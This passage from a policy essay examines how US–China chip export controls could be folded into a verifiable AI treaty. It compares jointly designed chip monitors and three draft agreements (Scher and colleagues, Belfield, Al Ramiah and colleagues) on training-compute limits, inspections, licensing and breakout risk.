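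The Act also requires the Commerce Department's report to Congress to include any recommendations for loosening export controls on chips that carry security mechanisms, so that companies could sell them to more countries. Lawmakers were probably thinking of countries such as Malaysia, but a bargain with China would need the same principle, that a buyer who accepts checks gets better access.

### Hardware that both countries design

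Engineers from both countries could design the verification hardware together, so that neither has to trust a device the other built in secret. They would publish the design, agree on a factory, and let each government take finished devices apart. Suppose the factory makes 1,000 monitors and somebody has tampered with 50 of them. If Chinese engineers dismantle 60 chosen at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered device (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). American engineers could run the same test on another sample. Sampling would not reveal a flaw in the shared design, so experts from both countries would need to study the plans for a long time first.

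Ansari compares three ways to build a meter for AI chips, and they differ in how well they would suit joint design:

- **Use the counters that Nvidia's chips already contain.** This is the cheapest option, but the owner can get at the counters too easily for a treaty to rely on them.
- **Spread thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip.** Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors, but Nvidia and Huawei would each have to build them into their own designs.
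- **Put a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed case beside the chip.** It would watch all the data going in and out, and its security core could use open-source designs such as OpenTitan, which both countries could examine.

A guarantee processor seems the best candidate for joint design because it is a separate part. But all data would have to pass through it, and nobody has published measurements of how much it would slow the chip. A fault in that processor would also defeat the whole system.

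Devices attached outside the chip, such as the network recorders in the six-layer proposal, would need even less cooperation from manufacturers. Inspectors could in principle use the same recorder on Huawei and Nvidia chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether such devices could cover every case. The devices would also have to protect laboratories' secrets, because the traffic between chips can reveal how a laboratory trains its models. Laboratories in both countries would want proof that the recorder reports only whether a run is permitted.

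American, Russian and international nuclear specialists worked on a similar problem from 1996 to 2002, developing instruments to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the warhead's design. They built prototypes, but the two governments never put a system into use. The work suggests that engineers from rival countries can agree on a measuring device, but that political interest may fade before they finish it.

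A determined government could defeat any jointly designed device that it kept in its own building for years. Ansari argues that treaty hardware should therefore be designed to be tamper-evident instead of tamper-proof, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use. A broken seal gives inspectors a reason to demand an explanation and a visit, even though it doesn't prove that anyone cheated. For that to work, the two governments would have to agree beforehand on how soon inspectors may come and what happens to China's chip supply if China turns them away.

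Export control officials trying to slow China would want a tracking device that Washington controls and can make stricter on its own, while treaty inspectors would need one that neither government can change alone and that sends both the same results. Engineers could use much of the same circuitry for both, but only if the Commerce Department did not control the keys or the power to issue updates. Under the Act's timetable, American companies will have to choose their first tracking mechanisms by the end of 2027, probably before any Chinese engineer has had a say in them.

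## Draft treaties that keep chip controls and include China

If China helped to run the chip controls, the Commerce Department would no longer have sole control of a system for tracking chips. The two countries could sell each other chips under inspection and jointly refuse to sell them to governments outside the agreement, much as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention restrict chemical trade with non-members. Three papers from 2024 and 2025 describe regimes in which access to chips would depend on accepting limits. Only one includes China as a founding member, and all three remain researchers' proposals.

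### The draft superintelligence agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, fears that artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) could cause human extinction. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fifteen-article treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, which could take decades. The treaty includes China from the start because an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause would last perhaps a couple of years unless the two countries also stopped everyone else.

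An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only when both agreed. A technical body would keep the registers and coordinate inspections, and either country could veto its decisions. Other countries could join the agreement, but the Council could amend it without their consent. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it does for its nuclear plants.

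The limits depend on how many operations a training run takes:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, the agreement would ban training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, who would check the training code first.
- Below 10²², developers could train without asking anyone.

These limits are far below the computation used to train today's frontier models. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and training Grok 4 took roughly 500 times the limit. Companies could keep running the models they already had, but could use no more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

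Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and put it in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Large data centres could stay where they were. Owners of small clusters would keep their chips but might have to move them and use them remotely. The deadline looks optimistic, because a timetable in the draft's appendix has authorities registering clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day but needing until the second year to register clusters of 16.

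The supply rules would reverse the existing controls on chip sales to China if it joined. Members could sell AI chips to each other with a presumption of approval, while sales to outsiders would face a presumption of denial. China would have to withhold Huawei's chips from outsiders too. Membership would give China a say in writing the control lists, as joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group did in 2004. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's consent even between members, because a country could join, build factories and then leave.

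The presumption would not guarantee China's access to chips, because the technical body would have to authorise each sale and the United States could veto its decisions. The same rule covers transfers inside the United States, so China could respond by blocking deliveries to American data centres. Each government could do great damage to the other's industry, which might deter both from using the veto or might let a single dispute disrupt every chip shipment.

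A member that broke the rules could face closer monitoring, economic sanctions or the loss of its hardware. If a country seemed about to build superintelligence, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

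Enforcement is weakest against the two founders, China and the United States. A challenge inspection would need the consent of the whole Council, so either could block one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused government no such veto. Each founder would still have its own intelligence agencies and the right to act alone, but an American strike on a Chinese data centre would risk nuclear war, whatever the two had promised about retaliation.

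### Two designs that start without China

The Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, builds on the existing export controls. The plan has four institutions:

- national rules for the largest training runs, with risk assessments and independent tests
- an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, check compliance and help spread the benefits of AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power
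- a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members would not sell large quantities of advanced chips to countries that the agency had not found compliant
- a partnership in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together

The Secure Chips Agreement would let China earn access to chips that Washington now refuses it regardless of its conduct. But Belfield expects the agency to start without China, because of hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. In the meantime, the United States and its allies would strengthen the controls to preserve their leverage. Belfield assumed that smuggling was "relatively small and insignificant", but Epoch AI's later estimate contradicts this. If smuggled chips supply a third of China's AI compute, the United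 States and its allies have less leverage than the plan requires.

Belfield calls a joint US–China development project "neither feasible nor desirable". The models would have military uses, and a Chinese partner might steal them. The allied partnership would instead keep China behind, and it conflicts with the offer in the Secure Chips Agreement. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively, so China might get only older chips even if it passed every inspection.

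The partnership could reassure China in other ways. Hiding a training run or planning a surprise attack would be harder with several governments involved. The partners could share edited risk assessments with Beijing and might even admit inspectors. China would know more about the American lead but would still have no prospect of closing it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" built into the chips. Each chip would be licensed for a fixed number of operations, after which it would stop or slow down until its owner obtained a new licence from an outside authority. Engineers could add a simple version to existing chips within about a year through a firmware update, but a capable government might forge the licences. The plan also includes quotas for chip production, similar to those the US government sets for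 controlled drugs, and quotas for individual buyers.

Al Ramiah and colleagues do not specify China's role. They suggest that the G7, the OECD or the United Nations could convene the council that sets export rules. Of these, China is a member only of the United Nations. They give the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples of places that would divide up the production quotas. If those governments also issued the licences, China's rivals could switch off the chips it bought.

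| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | US and China first, then as many countries as possible | US and allies first | Chip-producing countries at the centre of a global regime |
| Treatment of China | Founder with a veto | Probably outside, but could qualify for chips | Undefined |
| Role of chip controls | Joint refusal to supply outsiders | Leverage over countries without approved safeguards | Quotas for producers and buyers |
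| Verification | Inspectors at every cluster above 16 H100s | Chip registry and remote checks, later inspections | Chip registry, operation counts and audits |
| Sanctions | Loss of hardware, economic sanctions, force as a last resort | Loss of chip supply | Refused licences, fines, loss of supply |

### What China and the United States would give up

Under the superintelligence agreement, China would have to declare nearly all its AI chips, including smuggled ones, and let foreigners monitor SMIC's factories. Its laboratories could not train another model as large as DeepSeek-V3. The United States would give up more, because its companies have invested in far larger training runs and Chinese inspectors would have to approve even their medium-sized runs. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

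How much China would gain from extra chips depends on the training limit. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, a thousand H100s would reach it in twelve days, so a country with two million would need no more for training. China could still use extra chips to run permitted models for hundreds of millions of people, which is probably the use most hurt by the shortage. The low limit would also make the chips safer for the United States to sell. Belfield's regime would allow frontier training to continue, so the same chips would be more useful to China and the United States would be more reluctant to sell them.

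Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests it would care as much about reliable supply as about chip quality. A treaty it could enforce with its own veto would be safer for China than a licence the Commerce Department can revoke. But the American halt might matter more to China than any number of chips, especially if its leaders fear what the United States would do with a large lead in AI.

### Whether a limit would freeze China's lag

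The draft would limit training equally in both countries. This would stop the American lead in new models from growing, but it would leave three existing American advantages in place. One is that American companies could keep using their current models, which have been about seven months ahead of China's on average. That gap might be tolerable for a few years, but less so if the agreement lasted for decades.

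The United States has about 14 million H100-equivalents to China's two million. If both countries broke the agreement on the same day and used all their chips for a training run of 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly the size of the largest runs in December 2026, the United States would finish in one week and China in seven. This assumes the chips work at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Neither country could link all its chips together, but the ratio would be the same if each used a tenth of them.

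The third advantage is in manufacturing. The draft restricts research into better ways of making AI chips and more efficient designs. China's factories, already behind TSMC's, would have trouble catching up, and the United States could veto any purchase of foreign machines. China could import chips, but it would have given up much of the self-sufficiency it has pursued since 2014.

Equal ceilings on chip stocks would help China more than an equal limit on training would. The draft allows the Council to cap annual chip production but does not divide the total between countries. If the United States held its stock at 14 million while China added one million a year, the ratio would fall from seven to one to two to one in five years. In the example above, the United States would still finish in one week, but China would finish in two. Washington would have to accept a smaller margin of safety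 against Chinese cheating. Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leader lets its rival catch up, suggests that restraint may require this.

Shared inspection would make disclosure less risky for China. If only Chinese data centres were open to inspection, the Chinese government would be revealing its weaknesses to a rival. Under the draft, Chinese officials would have the same access to data centres in Virginia and Texas. Each government could then use what it learned against the other, so both would have a reason to keep the inspectors' findings confidential.

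Easing controls on a set schedule would help most with the manufacturing gap. For example, the treaty could release one older generation of chipmaking machines to China after two years of successful inspections and the next after four. China would then know that its lag had an end date. But Scher and colleagues have good reason to be strict about these machines, because a factory can supply chips for many years after its owner leaves an agreement.

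### The order of controls and verification

The hardest step is getting from the present controls to shared ones. If the United States lifted its controls before inspections worked, it could reimpose them later but not recover the chips already exported. Chinese companies might also have installed chipmaking machines by then. If the United States kept its controls until verification was complete, China might never agree. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure on-chip monitoring will take another two to five years to develop, and refitting existing chips could take one or two more. Huawei would be improving its own chips meanwhile, so the American offer to lift controls would lose value.

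History suggests that agreeing on inspections could take even longer. Belfield points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed on its model for inspections only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. AI may advance too quickly for governments to take that long.

Scher and colleagues avoid some of the delay by relying at first on human inspectors instead of new hardware. The inspectors would have continuous access to data centres while engineers worked on better tools. If the inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and the inspectors would check that they stayed off. Confirming that a chip has no power is much easier than working out which computation it is performing.

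The draft's appendix also describes a gradual route:

1. The two presidents make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. Their governments set up secure lines of communication, announce major training runs in advance and confidentially disclose their most important AI systems and data centres.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
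4. The full agreement takes effect.

The incident channel agreed in September 2026 would belong to the second stage, although the two governments have not made the first-stage declaration. The appendix does not specify when existing American chip controls on China would end, but they would presumably remain until the new supply rules took effect in the fourth stage. In that case, China would disclose its data centres in the second stage while the controls were still in force, so any promise not to use the disclosures for enforcement would have to come before China made them.

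A safer order would begin with rented chips, as in a staged exchange of chips for safety steps. Washington could then deliver chips with short operating licences to inspected sites in China, followed by ordinary chips and finally chipmaking machines. The licences proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues would reduce the main risk of delivering chips early, because a chip would stop working if nobody renewed its licence.

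China would want protection against American officials withholding licence renewals during a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs. One possibility is to renew licences automatically unless inspectors report a specific breach by a fixed date. Another is to require both governments to approve renewals in both countries, so that each could shut down the other's data centres. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches as an option but leave them out of their draft. After the H20 dispute, China would be unlikely to accept any version that worked only on China's chips.

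### Breakout, better algorithms and political will

Critics of the superintelligence agreement can object that it leaves too many chips in existence. A government that expelled the inspectors could begin a forbidden training run at once, and others might have only weeks to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that scrapping chips and factories could extend that time to a decade or more, but they keep both because people benefit from existing AI. They trust inspectors to notice a violation and governments to act on it. That answer is reasonable if the violator is a small country, but less so if it is China or the United States, which could resist military pressure.

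Better algorithms would weaken the training limit over time. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, then in six years a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations would match a run of 7 × 10²⁶ today, which is more than was used to train Grok 4. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research on more capable general AI and on more efficient training. They think governments could enforce this through interviews, whistleblowers and auditors, because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers.

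Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead have experts lower the limit whenever a new model achieved the same test results with less computation. This avoids policing research, but it would work only for a limited time. After six years at the same rate, the limit would have to fall to about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, which 16 H100s could reach in a day. Inspectors would then have to find clusters that small worldwide.

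The research ban would also be harder to enforce if AI systems did the research, because interviewing 5,000 people would reveal little about work done by software. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not seem capable enough to do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now expect AI research by AI systems to determine the pace of progress within a few years, according to Gizmodo. If they are right, inspectors would also have to check what permitted models were working on, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive controls.

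None of the designs can create the political will it needs. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop AI development. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would act, since even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify doing so. They say governments should have a treaty text ready, and warn that waiting would make verification harder because chips would spread and governments might build secret data centres. Al Ramiah and colleagues likewise set out what a pause would require without assuming that governments want one.

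Events since then support only part of this argument. The US and Chinese governments have become worried enough to exchange warnings, but the Trump administration opposes any global AI rules, so it is unlikely to let Chinese officials approve training runs in American data centres.

### The shared limits that AI companies proposed in late 2026

Leaders of American AI companies have proposed lighter measures. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes for voluntary slowdowns until there are shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges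 Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* describes his proposal as common requirements that would determine when a company may continue scaling, but leaves open whether competing laboratories and governments can agree on them.

Altman and Pachocki have also joined Anthropic's call for an international AI watchdog, according to Gizmodo.

Both ideas depend on Chinese laboratories taking part. A watchdog could test Kimi K3 without China's consent because its weights are published, but it could not do the same with a model that Moonshot kept private. American laboratories would also reach a common limit first. If they stopped there and China's laboratories did not, the seven-month gap could close before the Americans finished their safety work.
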